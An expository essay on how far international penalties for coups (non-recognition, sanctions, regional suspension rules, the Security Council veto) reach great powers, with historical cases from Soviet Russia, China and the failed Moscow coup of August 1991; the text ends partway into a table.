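# Why international constraints on coups barely reach great powers

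## What other states can do about a coup, and which states the rules cover

When a group seizes power in a country by force or by decree, foreign governments can carry on as before, or they can refuse to recognise the new rulers, cut aid and trade, and shut them out of international bodies. They have applied these penalties very unevenly. In May 1993 President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala closed his country's congress. Foreign governments put Guatemala's aid and trade at risk, and the attempt ended in Serrano's exile (Cameron 1998, *Latin-American Autogolpes*). That September President Boris Yeltsin of Russia dissolved his own parliament by decree. US President Bill Clinton telephoned him that day to express support, and again on 5 October, the day after tanks had shelled the parliament building, to congratulate him on his handling of the crisis, according to transcripts published by the National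 Security Archive (2023).

The rules that governments have written against coups since the early 1990s cover small countries like Guatemala fairly well but hardly cover great powers. Despite its deep economic trouble, Russia still counted as a great power, along with the United States and, increasingly, China.

### Coups and self-coups

Political scientists mostly use the definition of a coup in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011): an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. It excludes popular uprisings, rebel armies and foreign invasions. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. By that test the Soviet attempt of August 1991, which removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, failed.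 The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a planning guide for American officials, reports more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950.

In a self-coup (*autogolpe* in Spanish), a leader already in office seizes unlawful powers, for example by closing parliament. Both events of 1993 were self-coups. The model came from Peru, where President Alberto Fujimori dissolved congress in April 1992 and later won re-election. *The Dilemmas of Democratization in the Andes* counts Serrano and Yeltsin among the leaders who copied it. Powell and Thyne dropped 52 self-coups from their list of candidate coups because nobody is trying to unseat the executive in such cases. Lawmakers have often defined coups the same way. A rule against the "overthrow" of a government may not cover a president who stays in office and strips the other branches of their power.

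### How outside pressure should deter plotters

Other states can respond to a coup mainly through recognition and sanctions. Recognition is a state's acceptance that a group is the lawful government of another state. Sanctions are economic or diplomatic penalties, including the suspension of aid and loans. The state that imposes them is called the sender, and the state they are imposed on is called the target.

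Whoever controls the capital can normally borrow in the country's name and sell its oil, timber or minerals with good legal title. Sampford and Palmer, in *Protecting Democracy*, call these the borrowing and resource privileges, and argue that by granting them to usurpers, other countries have given people a financial incentive to attempt coups. A later elected government has to repay the usurpers' loans. If foreign lenders and buyers refused to deal with coup governments, there would be less to gain from a coup.

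People plotting a coup usually need the support or acquiescence of insiders, meaning officers, officials and business people. Powell and Thyne note that Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's attempt to take over Senegal in 1962 failed because he could not win support throughout the military. An officer asked to join a coup has to guess whether it will succeed and what a share in it would be worth. Expected penalties make that share less valuable, since a government without foreign loans pays its army late and an army without foreign partners loses its training and spare parts. Officials worry about travel bans, and exporters about losing customers. Some of these insiders will refuse to join or will wait. Their hesitation makes success look less likely to everybody else, so a modest penalty can have a large effect if insiders expect it beforehand.

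The idea dates back to at least 1913, when President Woodrow Wilson faced violent upheavals in Mexico and Nicaragua. He reasoned that fewer people in the Caribbean would attempt a revolution if they knew in advance that Washington would give a revolutionary government neither money nor political backing, according to *Woodrow Wilson's Use of the Non-Recognition Policy in Costa Rica*, which judges the policy harshly.

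The Council on Foreign Relations advises isolating coup leaders while the outcome is still open, because talking to them then can help them secure power. Once they are in control, it recommends negotiating with them over elections and a timetable. Sanctions give the most leverage when the threat to impose them or the promise to lift them is credible. Personal financial sanctions only hurt people who keep money in the international financial system, which leaders of coup-prone countries rarely do. Broad embargoes can anger the population and give the new rulers a foreign enemy to blame. Rulers who expect prison or death if they step down have a strong reason to endure almost any penalty.

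There is some evidence that international pressure works. Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1990 left the new leader durably in power, while most later ones led to competitive elections, and they argue that international pressure played a crucial part in the change. Their result concerns what happens after a coup succeeds. Whether pressure deters coups is harder to measure, because nobody records the plots that officers declined to join. Powell and Thyne leave plots and rumours out of their data, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. Still, coup attempts have become less frequent, and Plunkett and Tansey (2024), in *Norm waverers and norm enforcement*, cite evidence that this is partly due to the anti-coup norm, the expectation that governments which take power by coup will be penalised.

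### Recognition, from Tobar to Estrada

A state continues to exist when its government changes. After a coup, the question for other states is who may sign its treaties, collect the money it is owed and appoint its ambassadors. In *The Estrada Doctrine* (1931), the jurist Philip Jessup stressed this distinction between recognising a new state and recognising a new government.

The traditional test for a new government is effective control, meaning whether it actually runs the country. William Howard Taft, the former US president who was by then Chief Justice, applied this test as sole arbitrator between Britain and Costa Rica over the dealings of Federico Tinoco, who had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917. Taft held that a refusal of recognition is usually good evidence that a regime lacks control, but weaker evidence when the refusing state was objecting to how the regime came to power.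 Sampford and Palmer find the test perverse. They write that if terrorists occupied a company's head office, no securities regulator would let them trade in the company's name or mortgage its assets, yet international law has allowed coup-makers to do the equivalent with a state.

The main challenge to effective control came from Latin America. In a note of 15 March 1907, Ecuador's foreign minister, Carlos Tobar, proposed that states should at least withhold recognition from governments that came to power through revolution against the constitution. Five Central American republics put the Tobar doctrine into a treaty that year and tightened it in 1923. L. H. Woolsey's *The Recognition of the Government of El Salvador* (1934) reproduces both texts. Under the 1923 version, recognition was to be withheld even after an election if it brought in one of the coup's leaders, a close relative of one,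 or anybody who had been a minister or held high military command in the previous six months.

The United States never signed, but in 1923 it announced that it would follow the rule in Central America, and it did so in Honduras, Nicaragua and Guatemala. The policy failed in El Salvador. General Maximiliano Hernández Martínez took the presidency in December 1931, days after resigning as war minister, and Washington refused to recognise him. Costa Rica and El Salvador then withdrew from the treaty. In January 1934 the other three republics recognised Martínez, and the United States did so a day later. During the same period, Woolsey points out, the United States recognised new governments in Bolivia, Peru, Brazil, Panama, Argentina and Cuba under its ordinary policy. Non-recognition as a penalty for coups thus applied only to the five small republics of Central America.

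Defenders of non-recognition argued that it worked, citing the few revolutions and the absence of international wars in Central America since 1907. Critics called it intervention under another name and complained that it depended on technicalities. Jessup thought opinions could fairly differ on whether the treaties discouraged revolutions, though they plainly had not ended them. He had no doubt that recognition was a weapon for strong states to use on weak ones, since a revolutionary government in the Caribbean area had only a slight chance of surviving without it, especially without recognition from Washington.

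Other states had refused to recognize Mexican governments in the past. On 27 September 1930 Mexico's foreign secretary, Genaro Estrada, declared that Mexico would stop issuing statements of recognition, since they presumed a right to judge other countries' governments. It would keep or withdraw its diplomats as it saw fit. Jessup noted that under the Estrada doctrine diplomats still have to choose whom to deal with when one faction holds the capital and another holds the ports. The doctrine also treats a change of government by revolution the same as one by ballot.

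Lawyers still disagree about whether a government needs democratic legitimacy to be recognized. *Democratic Legitimacy as a Criterion for Recognizing a Government* argues that a regional custom requiring both legitimacy and control is forming in the Americas, but concedes that not everyone accepts this. Elsewhere, effective control remains the safer guide, and a regime that commands a great power's army and territory passes that test without outside help.

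### The written rules, body by body

According to Tansey (2017), in *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm*, the norm against coups entered international rulebooks in the early 1990s. The table lists the main rules and whether they cover the United States, Russia and China.

| Rule | United States | Russia | China | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | No | No | No | Suspension, then travel bans and asset freezes |
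| Organization of American States | Yes | No | No | Suspension by two-thirds vote |
| Commonwealth | No | No | No | Suspension |
| European Union | No | No | No | Loss of voting rights |
| US aid law (Section 7008) | As donor only | Only if it receives US aid | Only if it receives US aid | End of direct aid |
| Moscow Document, 1991 | Yes | Yes, in the Soviet Union's place | No | None |

The African Union has the strictest rules. Its Lomé Declaration of 2000 and its legally binding charter on democracy provide for suspending a member after an unconstitutional change of government. The perpetrators have six months to restore constitutional order, including through elections in which they may not stand, or they face targeted sanctions. The union suspended Madagascar in 2009, Egypt in 2013 and Mali in 2021, though its members split over how to respond to Zimbabwe in 2017.

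The Organization of American States (OAS) is the only body with a real penalty for coups that has a great power as a member. The first version of that penalty was narrow. The *Protocol of Amendment to the Charter of the Organization of American States*, which dates from December 1992 and came into force in September 1997, allows the OAS to suspend a member whose democratically constituted government has been overthrown by force. That wording would not have covered Serrano's self-coup.

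The OAS's *Inter-American Democratic Charter* (2001) also covers an "unconstitutional alteration of the constitutional regime that seriously impairs the democratic order". Any member state or the Secretary General can ask the Permanent Council to meet. The Council tries diplomacy, and if that fails it calls a special session of the General Assembly, where two thirds of the member states must vote to suspend a member. Lifting the suspension also takes two thirds. The article on suspension mentions only an "interruption" of the democratic order, so a president who had only "altered" the constitution could argue that it does not apply.

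On paper, the other countries of the Americas could suspend the United States from the OAS. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, was in Lima for the signing on 11 September 2001, according to Legler's *Why a Shield for Democracy in the Americas is Under Strain*. But suspension only takes away a government's place in OAS meetings. It doesn't cut off trade or freeze bank accounts, and the suspended member keeps all its obligations. Honduras had good reason to mind when the OAS suspended it in 2009, but the United States would lose mostly prestige.

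The Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British territories, suspended Zimbabwe over its March 2002 election. Article 7 of the European Union's treaty lets member governments strip a member of its voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of democratic values, once all the others agree that the breach exists. None of the three great powers belongs to either body. The United States belongs to NATO, whose founding treaty affirms democracy but has no coup provision. The alliance did nothing about coups in Greece and Turkey.

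Aid laws instead bind the country giving the aid. Section 7008 of the annual US foreign aid legislation bars direct assistance to the government of any country where the military has deposed the "duly elected head of government" (Congressional Research Service, *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations*, 2025). The Council on Foreign Relations lists five countries under such restrictions: Niger, Burkina Faso, Myanmar, Mali and Sudan. The secretary of state decides whether the law applies and has no deadline for doing so. Since the 2023 fiscal year, the secretary has also been able to waive it for individual programmes, which has happened once, for Gabon in 2024. The law does not affect countries that receive no American aid. It also does not cover a self-coup, because the elected head of government is still in office.

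### The Moscow Document

The United States and the Soviet Union once committed to opposing coups in each other's territory. In September 1991, weeks after the failed coup against Gorbachev, 38 states met in Moscow under the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the forerunner of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Gorbachev gave an opening address.

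In paragraph 17 of the CSCE's *Document of the Moscow Meeting of the Conference on the Human Dimension* (1991), the participating states "condemn unreservedly" forces that try to take power from a representative government against the will of the people, as expressed in free elections, and against the constitutional order. If anyone overthrows or tries to overthrow a legitimately elected government, the other states "will support vigorously" that state's legitimate organs. The participants also declared that such commitments are the legitimate concern of all of them and do not belong exclusively to a state's internal affairs, which was a significant concession for the United States and the Soviet Union as rival superpowers.

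It is a political promise, though, with no treaty behind it, and it carries no penalty. Under the document, a state backed by nine others can send up to three rapporteurs to a country where it sees a particularly serious threat, even without an invitation. The rapporteurs establish the facts, may give advice, and report within three weeks. A committee of senior officials may then decide on follow-up. No government has to cut aid, withhold recognition or suspend another state.

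Paragraph 17 is also of little use when elected institutions fight each other, because each side can claim to be the legitimate organ. On 4 October 1993, two years after the Moscow meeting, Russia's elected president, Boris Yeltsin, had tanks shell the elected parliament, and the United States supported him. China never took part in the CSCE and has made no comparable promise.

### The Security Council veto

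That leaves the United Nations, to which all three belong. The UN Charter generally treats a coup as an internal matter unless it threatens international peace. If the Security Council decides that a coup does, it can order sanctions that every member state must apply, or authorise force. In the early 1990s it authorised an intervention in Haiti to return the deposed president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide.

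The UN Security Council could not impose sanctions or authorize force against a great power after a coup there. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are permanent members, and any of them can veto a substantive resolution. A government that had just seized power in Washington, Moscow or Beijing would presumably control its country's vote within hours. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

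Permanent members can also use the veto to protect friendly governments. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, Plunkett and Tansey write, Russia and China kept the Security Council from acting and urged mild language in its statements. The permanent members have also resisted any rule requiring the same response to comparable coups, preferring to judge case by case.

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which can decide which delegation represents a country. Sampford and Palmer count five cases in which its Credentials Committee declined to recommend a government's representatives. The Assembly has voted once to change who holds a permanent member's seat, in 1971, when it gave China's seat, and with it the Security Council veto, to the People's Republic, whose government had controlled the mainland for twenty-two years.

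## Soviet Russia, 1917 to 1933: sixteen years without American recognition

In early November 1917 Vladimir Lenin's Marxist party, the Bolsheviks, seized power by force in Petrograd, the capital, and then in Moscow. They overthrew the unelected Provisional Government, which had run Russia since the Tsar abdicated in March. It is arguable whether this was a coup in Powell and Thyne's sense, because the Bolsheviks held no government office but led Petrograd's soviet, or workers' council, and had much of the city's garrison on their side. Their dispersal of the elected Constituent Assembly in January 1918 is easier to classify. The rival Socialist-Revolutionary party had won the most votes in the election.

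Other governments blockaded Soviet Russia, sent troops, refused it credit and withheld recognition. The United States broke off relations on 6 December 1917 and did not recognise the Soviet government until November 1933. By then all the other major powers had recognised it, and American companies had been selling it machinery for a decade.

### Troops, blockade and unpaid debts

Germany, at war with Russia in 1917, was the first great power to make terms with the Bolsheviks. In the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, on 3 March 1918, Lenin gave up Poland, Finland, Ukraine and the Baltic region in return for peace. According to Mawdsley (2014), in *International Responses to the Russian Civil War (Russian Empire)*, the conservative politicians and generals in Berlin preferred, for the time being, a weak and pliable Lenin to the alternatives.

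Britain, France, the United States and Japan landed troops in Russia in 1918, largely to keep fighting Germany in the east. These forces held a few remote northern ports and Vladivostok on the Pacific. Germany's surrender that November opened the Baltic and Black Sea routes to Russia but removed the Allies' main reason for going. A French expedition landed at Odessa in December 1918 and left the following April. In Britain, servicemen waiting for demobilisation rioted, and the Labour Party's conference hinted at strikes against the intervention. The British mostly sent supplies to the Whites, the Bolsheviks' Russian opponents. The last American soldiers left Siberia in April 1920 and the last Japanese in late 1922.

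The naval blockade ended sooner. Its legal basis lapsed in July 1919, when Germany ratified the Treaty of Versailles, but the Allies continued it for another six months (*Chronology of Principal Events*). On 16 January 1920 they agreed to permit trade with Russian cooperative societies, which the Soviet government by then controlled. According to a Reuter report in the Taranaki Daily News, *Trade with Russia* (1920), this implied no change of policy towards that government.

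The Bolsheviks caused the refusal of credit themselves. In February 1918 the Soviet Central Executive Committee (1918) annulled all foreign loans "unconditionally and without any exceptions". The cancelled foreign debt came to 16 billion roubles, according to the Presidential Library's *The decree on abolition of the state loans*. By cancelling it, Lenin gave up most of the borrowing privilege he had gained by taking the capital less than three months earlier.

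### Why Washington refused

Secretary of State Bainbridge Colby gave the American reasons in a note that the State Department (1920) sent to the Italian ambassador on 10 August 1920. He wrote that the Bolsheviks were a small minority who had taken the machinery of government "by force and cunning" and had not permitted a popular election since. But he disclaimed any wish to tell Russians what kind of government they should have. He refused recognition instead because, he said, the Bolsheviks boasted of signing agreements they had no intention of keeping and thought their own survival depended on revolutions in every other great country, including the United States. He expected Soviet embassies to become channels for revolt.

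Colby's refusal therefore had less to do with how the Bolsheviks took power than with what they did afterwards, which makes it an imperfect test of non-recognition as a penalty for coups. The Allies had no general objection to coups in Russia. Admiral Aleksandr Kolchak, the White leader they backed, became dictator in Siberia through a coup at Omsk in November 1918, with the approval of local British military representatives. In May 1919 the Allied leaders promised him support and hinted at recognition if he pursued liberal policies. The Red Army drove him out of Omsk that November.

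### The others recognise Moscow

Britain was the first of the wartime Allies to change course. By November 1919 Prime Minister David Lloyd George was publicly implying that the intervention had failed, and on 16 March 1921 his government signed a trade agreement with Moscow. Both sides promised to stop hostile propaganda. The agreement amounted to de facto recognition, in which Britain accepted that the Bolsheviks ran the country but did not establish full diplomatic relations.

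British courts soon gave effect to Britain's recognition of the Soviet government. In *Luther v Sagor*, the Soviet government had nationalised a company's Russian mill and sold its plywood to a London buyer, and the company sued the buyer. The company won at first because Britain had not yet recognised the Soviet government. In May 1921, after recognition, the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, which meant Soviet officials could sell confiscated property in London with good title.

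Germany went further at Rapallo on 16 April 1922. The European powers were then meeting nearby in Genoa, where the Allies hoped to make Russia accept its old debts in exchange for help with reconstruction. The German and Soviet delegations slipped away and signed their own treaty, which restored full diplomatic relations and cancelled their war claims on each other. Germany also gave up compensation for nationalised German property, provided that Moscow paid no other country for similar losses. This made it more expensive for Moscow to settle with Britain or France, since any such payment to them would reopen the German claims.

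Britain gave the Soviet government full recognition on 1 February 1924, under its first Labour government. Italy followed within days, France in October, and Japan in January 1925. The governments that recognized it early hoped for orders and influence, while the others gained less and less by waiting. Siegel (1996) notes in *Loans and Legitimacy* that the British wanted stability in Europe, while the defeated Germans had no alternative.

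Recognition did not get the debts paid either. Years of Anglo-Soviet talks produced no settlement. In December 1931 the Soviet side still insisted that any deal come with a new credit or loan, according to a note read into Hansard (1932), the record of the British Parliament. Britain refused that condition. British investors finally received about 2 per cent of what Russia had owed them in 1986.

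### American trade without recognition

The American government lifted its wartime restrictions on trade with Russia in July 1920, a month before Colby's note. Moscow had already sent an engineer, Ludwig Martens, to New York as an unofficial ambassador. Siegel writes that Martens contacted nearly a thousand American firms before the authorities forced him out in early 1921. Soviet purchasing companies, chiefly the Amtorg Trading Corporation, replaced him. American judges were accommodating too. In 1923 a New York court rejected a fur company's claim for goods seized in Siberia, holding that the Soviet state existed whether or not Washington recognised it.

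A British minister gave Parliament these figures for exports to Russia, in millions of pounds, which Hansard (1929) printed.

| Exporter | Full recognition | 1923 | 1924 | 1925 | 1926 | 1927 | 1928 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1922 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| Britain | 1924 | 4.5 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 14.4 | 11.3 | 4.8 |
| France | 1924 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | not available | 1.4 |
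| United States | 1933 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 14.3 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 14.9 |

British sales to Russia rose fourfold in the two years around recognition, but American sales rose eightfold in the same period without recognition. Much of the increase probably came from the recovery of Russian farming, which had grain to export again from 1923. British sales fell after Britain broke off relations in May 1927, following a police raid on the London offices of Arcos, the Soviet trading company. Britain restored relations in 1929. By 1928 the United States was selling Russia three times as much as Britain was and ten times as much as France.

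The Soviet Union could afford American machines because other countries bought its goods. In 1927–28 it imported $96.7 million from the United States and exported only $14.4 million there, by the Soviet Union Information Bureau's count. Britain was its best customer. In 1930 Britain bought £34.2 million of Soviet goods and sold the Soviets £9.3 million of its own, according to Hansard (1932). American non-recognition would have hurt the Soviet economy only if Britain and Germany had also stopped buying Soviet grain, timber and oil.

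American officials gradually made trade with the Soviet Union easier. As commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, who detested Bolshevism, worked to loosen the limits on credit, and in 1927 the government approved long-term private lending for Soviet purchases. Exports rose from $65 million that year to $114 million in 1930. In 1931 the Soviet Union bought 97 per cent of American turbine exports and about two thirds of lathe exports. Siegel argues that these orders did more to change policy than all the campaigners for recognition.

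Companies faced a smaller version of the choice their governments faced. Lammot Du Pont, the president of the chemical company, complained that the Soviets had no notion of integrity or property rights. But his firm sold them a process for making fertiliser ingredients for $150,000 plus engineering costs, after spending $27 million to develop it. If it had refused, a competitor would probably have taken the order.

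### The bargain of November 1933

By the time Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, Soviet-American trade had collapsed. Soviet purchases in the United States fell to $12.6 million in 1932, about a tenth of the previous year's. Moscow was short of foreign currency and angry about American tariffs, but it was also cutting orders partly to put pressure on Washington. Nikolai Krestinskii, the deputy foreign commissar, told colleagues in the Politburo that losing Soviet orders would give American business and political circles a reason to reconsider non-recognition.

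The effect of withholding recognition is hard to establish. Roosevelt wanted exports during the Depression, and former senator Smith Brookhart predicted Soviet purchases of $520 million a year, as TIME's *The Cabinet Great Day Grey Dusk* (1933) reported. Government officials expected about $40 million. Siegel thinks Roosevelt's most compelling reason for recognizing the Soviet Union was Japan, which had seized Manchuria in 1931 and threatened Soviet Siberia. Normal relations between the two countries might make Japan more cautious.

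Robert Kelley, who ran the State Department's Eastern European division, wanted Soviet concessions before recognition. In *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of Eastern European Affairs (Kelley)*, he warned that Britain and France had made no progress on debts after recognising Moscow. He put American losses at about $630 million, more than half of it in confiscated property. Roosevelt was in more of a hurry, and he and the Soviet foreign commissar, Maxim Litvinov, settled the terms in Washington in a few days.

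On 16 November 1933 Roosevelt and Litvinov exchanged the letters collected in *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov*. Litvinov promised that his government would not interfere in American affairs, would restrain any organisation it funded from doing so, and would not allow groups on Soviet territory that aimed to overthrow the American government. He promised Americans in the Soviet Union freedom of worship and the legal protections that Germans had there under a 1925 treaty, including notice to a consul after an arrest. He also gave the United States the right to collect money that Americans owed to earlier Russian governments. The letters contained nothing about elections or how the Bolsheviks had come to power.

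Roosevelt and Litvinov postponed settling the debt. They initialled a separate "gentleman's agreement", *Memorandum by President Roosevelt and the Soviet Commissar for Foreign Affairs (Litvinov)*, under which the Soviet side would pay between $75 million and $150 million, or 12 to 24 per cent of Kelley's total, as extra interest on a new American loan. But in 1934 Congress barred loans to governments in default on their war debts, and the two sides could not agree on credits in any other form. The talks failed at the end of January 1935. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the Soviet Union (Wiley)*, Hull announced that the United States would close its consulate general, withdraw its naval and air attachés and cut its embassy staff.

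Litvinov calmly told the American chargé in Moscow, John Wiley, that it was good to put the talks "on ice" for a while. That summer the Communist International, the Moscow-based association of communist parties, held a congress there. The United States protested that this broke the pledge of non-interference, but the Soviet government rejected the protest. American exports to the Soviet Union averaged close to $70 million a year in the eight years before recognition and only about half that between 1933 and 1939.

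### What protected the regime, and what isolation cost it

Russia in 1917 was ruined, and its army was falling apart. It was a great power mainly because of its size and potential. Size and distance helped the Bolsheviks survive, but only narrowly. In October 1919 one White army came within 250 miles of Moscow and another reached the outskirts of Petrograd. Mawdsley points out that the Bolsheviks held on partly because they controlled the most developed part of the country and most of the stores left over from the war. A larger foreign army might well have beaten them, but after four years of world war no Allied government was willing to send one that far.

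Self-sufficiency explains very little. Lenin told foreign journalists he was eager for American trade, and in 1921 his government allowed some private business again because the economy had broken down. During the famine that followed, American relief workers fed millions, and Siegel thinks they may also have saved the regime. The major drive for self-sufficiency came with the Five-Year Plan at the end of the decade, and it depended on imported machinery.

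After 1920, rivalry among the other powers protected the Soviet regime better than anything else. Germany wanted to get around the victors of the First World War, Britain wanted markets, and the United States came to want a counterweight to Japan. Wilson had also refused to recognise Federico Tinoco in Costa Rica, who lost power in August 1919. Domestic revolt helped to bring him down, but he also had no other great power to turn to.

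Pressure on insiders could not work in the usual way in Russia either, because the Bolsheviks had expropriated business owners and many people with foreign money or connections had fled. Former Tsarist officers served in the Red Army, some under coercion, but losing foreign partners was not their main worry.

Isolation still hurt the Soviet government, mostly by making credit expensive. Kelley thought that cancelling debts and confiscating property had practically destroyed the basis for ordinary lending. Soviet buyers relied on supplier credits, which were short-term by the standards of industrial investment. By 1931 they owed about $500 million, largely to Germany and Britain. *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Wiley) to the Secretary of State* reported in February 1935 that Moscow was still fighting for better terms in three European countries, with poor results, and had paid cash in Britain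 to avoid the terms offered there.

The government therefore had to pay for industrial equipment largely with exports, especially grain, and from 1928 Stalin's officials took that grain from the peasants by force. Stalin had other reasons for breaking the peasantry, so the shortage of foreign credit does not explain the policy, though easier credit might have reduced the need for exports. The peasants, who had no say in repudiating the debt, suffered most.

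### The People's Republic of China

The United States refused to recognise the People's Republic of China for even longer. Mao Zedong's Communists came to power in 1949 by winning a civil war, which no definition of a coup covers, and the defeated government of the Republic of China survived on Taiwan. Washington could therefore keep recognising a rival government that had its own territory and army. In the Russian case, no such rival remained after the Whites lost.

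Recognition again came country by country. The Soviet Union recognised Mao's government the day after he proclaimed it, Britain in January 1950 and France in 1964. The United States imposed a near-total trade embargo after Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950 and kept it until 1971, the year the People's Republic took China's seat at the United Nations. The embargo hurt China, especially after it fell out with the Soviet Union around 1960 and lost Soviet aid. Even then, China could buy wheat from Canada and Australia, both American allies.

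As in 1933, a common adversary did much to end the refusal. President Richard Nixon went to Beijing in 1972 looking for a partner against the Soviet Union, and the United States recognised the People's Republic on 1 January 1979. To do so, it had to break off official relations with Taiwan and give notice that it would end their defence treaty.

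## Moscow, August 1991: a failed coup in a superpower that needed foreign credit

The Bolsheviks cancelled Russia's foreign debts and then had to do without ordinary loans for years. By the late 1980s, the Soviet Union bought more grain abroad than any other country, relied increasingly on borrowed money, and was asking Western governments for much more. On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken over from President Mikhail Gorbachev. Within two days the United States, Japan and the European Community had put aid on hold, and on the third day the coup collapsed.

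That sequence suggests that outside pressure worked. Most of the evidence points instead to Soviet commanders who were unwilling to attack a crowd.

### Three days in Moscow

The plotters, who called themselves the State Committee for the State of Emergency, included the men who ran nearly all of the country's armed forces: KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov, Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov and Interior Minister Boris Pugo. Vice President Gennady Yanayev was the nominal head. The plotters wanted to stop the Union Treaty, which was due for signature on 20 August and would have moved much of the central government's power to the republics. On Sunday 18 August they sent a delegation with an ultimatum to Gorbachev's holiday house at Foros in Crimea. Savranskaya (2011) writes in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* that he refused to cooperate and demanded to go back and face the Soviet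 parliament. They kept him at Foros and cut his telephone lines.

On Monday morning the state news agency announced that Gorbachev was ill, that Yanayev was taking over and that a six-month state of emergency had begun. Tanks from two divisions drove into Moscow. The committee banned political parties and independent newspapers, but it did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, whom Russian voters had elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier. Yeltsin went to the republic's parliament building, known as the White House, declared the committee's orders void, told soldiers not to obey them and called a general strike. Nobody was guarding the building. Yeltsin's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, recalls in *The Firebird* (2019) that the physicist Yuri Ryzhov walked in and began telephoning friends from Moscow's political clubs.

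By Tuesday a large crowd had put up barricades. Rodric Braithwaite, the British ambassador, walked round them that afternoon and wrote in his diary, *The dog days of the Soviet Union*, that he found it hard to imagine the people there resisting "an even halfway serious assault". He had also seen an army bulldozer nearby that could have cleared the barricades in moments.

Generals and KGB officers had met around midday to plan that assault, among them Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, and Boris Gromov of the Interior Ministry. According to a study on the website of RESDAL, a Latin American defence research network, nobody at the meeting refused his part. Grachev later testified that he thought the operation a "dubious idea" but did not say so. Meanwhile, he and the head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, were privately promising Yeltsin's side that they would defy an order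 to attack.

That night armoured vehicles ran into protesters in an underpass near the White House, and three civilians died. Yazov heard a report on the size of the crowd and halted the troops. A deputy minister quoted in *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces* (Foye, 1991) said the Defence Ministry's leadership ordered the troops out of Moscow at about nine on Wednesday morning. Several of the plotters flew to the Crimea to bargain with Gorbachev, who would not see them until Yeltsin's envoys had arrived. Gorbachev was back in Moscow before dawn on Thursday. Pugo shot himself, and the police arrested most of the others.

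### Monday abroad: "There's very little we can do"

US President George H. W. Bush heard the news at about midnight at his holiday home in Maine, when it was nearly seven on Monday morning in Moscow. He told reporters that he knew of no intelligence that had predicted a coup that night. But Gorbachev said in 2011 that Bush had telephoned him a few weeks before the coup to warn him of a threat to his safety, based on information from Moscow's mayor (AFP, 2011). Gorbachev left the future plotters in their posts.

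At 7.40 a.m. in Maine, Bush spoke to the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. The German note of the call is in the Wilson Center's *The Chancellor's Telephone Conversation with President George Bush* (1991). Kohl said that nobody would help the new rulers and that they could achieve nothing without help. He wanted every Western government to make the same five points:

1. The Soviet Union must keep all its treaties and agreements.
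2. It must continue with disarmament and arms control.
3. It would get more Western aid only if it respected human and civil rights and went on democratising.
4. Gorbachev deserved great respect for what he had achieved.
5. The West expected him to be unharmed.

Bush said he fully agreed. Only the third point carried a penalty, and none of them called for Gorbachev's return to office.

Minutes later Bush spoke to reporters, as transcribed in his *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters in Kennebunkport, Maine* (1991). He called the takeover "extra-constitutional" and said economic cooperation would be on hold. He would not hold back the START treaty, which he and Gorbachev had signed three weeks earlier to cut long-range nuclear weapons, because it served American interests. Asked whether he supported Yeltsin's general strike, he said, "we'll just see what happens on that", but soon added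 that he hoped people would heed Yeltsin's call. He thought Yanayev had "a certain commitment to reform". When a reporter asked what he could do to affect events, he answered that he could do very little beyond restating Western principles together with the Europeans.

Other leaders were no bolder. Prime Minister John Major announced that day that Britain had frozen its technical aid and that the European Community would discuss doing the same (Major 1991). Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup* reports that French President François Mitterrand treated the coup as an accomplished fact on Monday night. It also reports, citing British sources, that the major Western powers had secretly agreed beforehand to oppose any Soviet coup. Several of them still hinted at first that they might accept this one.

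Western governments had reasons to stay in contact with whoever controlled the Kremlin. Soviet missiles still pointed at the United States, Soviet troops were still in eastern Germany, and Washington wanted Moscow's help with a Middle East peace conference planned for October. Coup leaders in a small, aid-dependent country have nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

Late that afternoon in Washington, around midnight in Moscow, the United States hardened its position. Bush (1991), in *Statement on the Attempted Coup in the Soviet Union*, condemned a "misguided and illegitimate effort" and backed Yeltsin's demand for Gorbachev's restoration. He promised to avoid anything that would lend the coup legitimacy and refused to support economic aid while unconstitutional rule lasted. He also said he had no interest in a new cold war.

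### Tuesday to Thursday: the freeze and the thaw

On Tuesday morning Bush tried again to reach Gorbachev, but a Kremlin receptionist told the White House that it could not be done "at this time", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Phone Fails Bush as Diplomatic Tool* (1991). Bush did reach Yeltsin, for the first time since the coup began. He then said in *The President's News Conference in Kennebunkport, Maine, on the Attempted Coup* (1991) that the United States would not have normal relations with the Soviet Union while the coup lasted.

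Bush refused to say whether he would withhold recognition for good if the committee held on. He also declined to recognise Lithuania and the other two Baltic republics, which had elected governments and were demanding independence. Recognising them would have hurt the coup's leaders, who had seized power to hold the Union together, and it would have cost Washington no money. But Bush still regarded Gorbachev as the Soviet president, and Gorbachev also opposed immediate independence.

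The same day, the European Community's foreign ministers met in The Hague and suspended aid until Gorbachev returned to office (Chartier 1991, *The EEC suspends its aid until constitutional order is re-established*). The Los Angeles Times' *Cutting Off Aid* listed the amounts.

| Sender | Suspended or in doubt | Continued |
|---|---|---|
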